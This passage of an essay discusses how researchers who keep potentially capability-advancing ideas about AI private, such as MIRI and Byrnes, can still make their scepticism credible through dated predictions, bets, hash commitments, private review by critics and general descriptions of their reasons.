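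The team was supposed to keep the ideas Soares did share private unless he approved. This was hard to do because the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, so they couldn't easily separate his ideas from their own. They would have needed a long conversation about where each part of an idea came from before telling outsiders anything, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later replied that the agreement had left such decisions to Vivek Hebbar, a member of the team, and that he had perhaps not made this clear to the others.

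Kwa concluded that they had been "overly cautious". They had feared that their way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI, but he thought they never had enough evidence for this. He also doubted that a breakthrough would have come all at once, so he thought they could have worked in public until their results became impressive and only then gone private. That would be sensible for most research, but it would work less well for the algorithms Byrnes has in mind, which he expects to look unimportant until it is nearly too late.

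Someone from the team thought the project had only a small chance of a big success, but that sharing its ideas might carry roughly a 15 per cent chance of greatly helping people who make AI more capable, whether or not the project succeeded. They admitted that it is hard to tell a 10 per cent chance of this from a 1 per cent chance, and anyone who estimates h has the same difficulty.

Soares didn't claim a high p. He wrote that he might have ideas that could speed up AI, which was very different from being confident that any of them worked, and added, "Most ideas don't work!" A person can believe this and still be right to keep quiet, but only if the harm would be very large. With b at 2 and c at 4, an idea that has a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth hiding only if h exceeds 78, about twenty times the value of correcting it.

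### Dated predictions and bets

A sceptic can also publish part of what she knows, most simply by publishing what her reason predicts and keeping the reason private. The prediction needs a date, a task, a judge and a description of the systems it covers. She might predict that before the end of 2028, no system that began by learning to predict human text will run a small shop at a profit for a year without human help, whatever training or software its developers add. This wording covers systems with reinforcement learning and scaffolding, so she can't use those additions as an excuse if she turns out to be wrong.

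A prediction is useful evidence if people who disagree with her expect something else. Suppose each of her predictions has a 90 per cent chance of coming true if her theory is right and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds of her theory by 1.5, so three independent successes would raise a listener's confidence in it from 50 per cent to 77 per cent. A failure after that would divide the odds by four and lower his confidence to 46 per cent.

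According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in forecasting how much progress MIRI would make that year in different areas of research. An organisation can publish such forecasts without publishing the research. But somebody has to judge how much progress it made, and outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the work.

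Predictions about LLMs are easier to check, but a precise one can reveal the mechanism. If a sceptic lists ten tasks that LLMs will fail and all ten require the same operation, a good engineer will notice. A list of failures also gives companies a target, as ARC-AGI did. She can protect the idea by choosing a large, messy task, such as running the shop, which an LLM could fail for many reasons, but a correct prediction would then be weaker evidence for her theory.

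Bets add a penalty for being wrong. Yudkowsky once bet that physicists were wrong to think the Higgs boson existed, and lost. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later cited that mistake when he assessed how well Yudkowsky understands the way science works. So a bet can leave a record that people use years later, even if they never studied the argument behind it.

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they're right. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars immediately, and Yudkowsky has to pay back 200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. A sceptic could avoid the problem by betting on something with an earlier result, such as the shop.

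A bet shows that the sceptic believes her conclusion strongly enough to risk the money. It doesn't show that her reason is good, since people with bad theories can be just as sincere. A small stake is weak evidence even of sincerity. Bets also appeal most to people who want to be believed, and Byrnes says he isn't trying to convert anyone, so he has little to gain from betting.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the reason

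A sceptic can keep her reason secret and still prove later that she had it today. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment, and it takes four steps.

1. She writes the reason down in full, including which systems it covers and what she expects to happen, and adds a long string of random characters at the end.
2. She runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.
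3. She posts the fingerprint somewhere public, where other people will keep dated copies of it, and stores the file safely.
4. When she decides that the reason is no longer dangerous, she publishes the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

The random characters keep a short reason from being guessed. Without them, someone could hash a few hundred guesses about what LLMs lack and check whether any hash matched hers.

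Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters in alphabetical order, "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that these were the letters of a Latin phrase meaning "as the extension, so the force". He could then prove that he had the law first, without having helped his rivals use it. But nobody who saw the letters in 1676 could tell whether the law was true.

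The modern version has the same limit. The fingerprint proves what the sceptic wrote and that she wrote it by a certain date, but not that her theory is any good. She could also cheat by committing to ten theories that contradict each other and later opening only the one that came true. To rule this out, she can number her commitments and promise to open all of them. She should also say when she will open them, for instance in 2035 or as soon as somebody else publishes the idea, because otherwise she can leave a failed theory sealed for ever.

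The fingerprint is almost useless to a funder who has to decide this year, but it would help much more with later arguments about what a sceptic originally meant. In April 2023 Byrnes could have listed the abilities he thought LLMs would always lack and published a separate fingerprint for each. He could then have revealed any item that LLMs had since mastered, or that other people had written about, and kept the rest secret. Readers would know how many items there were and how many he had got wrong. He could still do this for his present list, with almost no effort and very little risk.

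### Letting a critic read it in private

None of these methods lets anyone judge today whether the reason is good. To find out, someone other than the sceptic has to read it, ideally someone who expects to disagree.

Kwa's team found such a reader late in the project, when it talked to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had previously worked at MIRI. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The most important was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to make easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. This criticism lowered p, because it meant the project was less promising than the team had thought. It also lowered h, because ideas that resemble other people's are unlikely to help a company much. The team could have learned both things from one conversation months earlier,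 without publishing anything.

The earlier worked example shows what a review could do for outsiders. The listener's confidence that LLMs are a dead end rose from 50 to 67 per cent when he heard the claim without the reason for it, and a funder needed 80 per cent before moving any money. Suppose a critic who is right four times out of five reads the reason and announces only whether it is sound. If the critic says it is sound, the listener's confidence should rise to 81 per cent, just enough for the funder to act. If the critic says it is not, his confidence should fall to 53 per cent.

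Review also makes the sceptic's own decision easier. If she is 50 per cent sure of her reason, publishing it would lose 2 on average. If a review corrects mistakes half as well as publication, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the critic leaks or uses the idea, then c is 2 and the expected harm of showing a correct reason falls from 10 to 0.5. Even if she counts no benefit from showing the critic a correct reason, the review is worth 0.75 on average, and it remains worthwhile as long as she is less than 80 per cent sure.

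Confiding the reason to a critic can go wrong in several ways. She may pick a friend, whose approval would mean very little, or someone who doesn't know enough about brains or LLMs to find the mistake. If the critic rejects the reason, she can say that the critic misunderstood it, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If the critic accepts it, the public still doesn't learn the reason, and two people are now withholding it. A critic who works for an AI company may also be tempted to use the idea there.

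She can reduce some of these risks by agreeing with the critic, before the critic reads anything, on which questions the critic will answer in public and that the answers will be published whatever they are. The critic could say whether the argument covers LLMs that retrain themselves, whether its main idea is already in print, and whether it seems dangerous. MIRI considered a related arrangement. Soares wrote that keeping results private by default left MIRI free to choose whom to tell about each one, including other closed safety groups. METR's researchers had a role somewhat like the critic's when they examined Anthropic's internal evidence and published their conclusion without the redacted details. But they could draw on company data, while a critic of a theoretical reason has mainly the argument itself to examine.

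### Saying what kind of reason it is

A sceptic takes the least risk by describing her reason without revealing the mechanism. She can say whether the reason is theoretical or empirical, how confident she is in it, and who has checked it.

Byrnes did the first two in 2023, and readers can use what he disclosed. For example, he thinks AGI will probably not be a deep neural network, so a reader who is sure it will be one knows that they disagree with him about more than LLMs.

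MIRI went a little further in 2018. It withheld technical details but said that it wanted new foundations for AI that were transparent from the beginning, and that it was testing its ideas by writing software. It also named the programming language it mostly used. Because MIRI had described the project in these general terms, outsiders could learn something from its announcement two years later that the project had failed.

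Descriptions like these prove nothing, because a confident sceptic with a poor theory can write an impressive one. The most informative part is probably who has checked the reason, since others can ask the people named. Byrnes thanked two people for critical comments on a draft of his 2023 post, but the post doesn't contain the withheld ideas, and he didn't say whether anyone had read those. He could say so without helping anybody build AGI. If two well-informed critics have read his case and found no serious mistake, a listener should move well above 67 per cent. If nobody has read it, the listener should probably stay below that.
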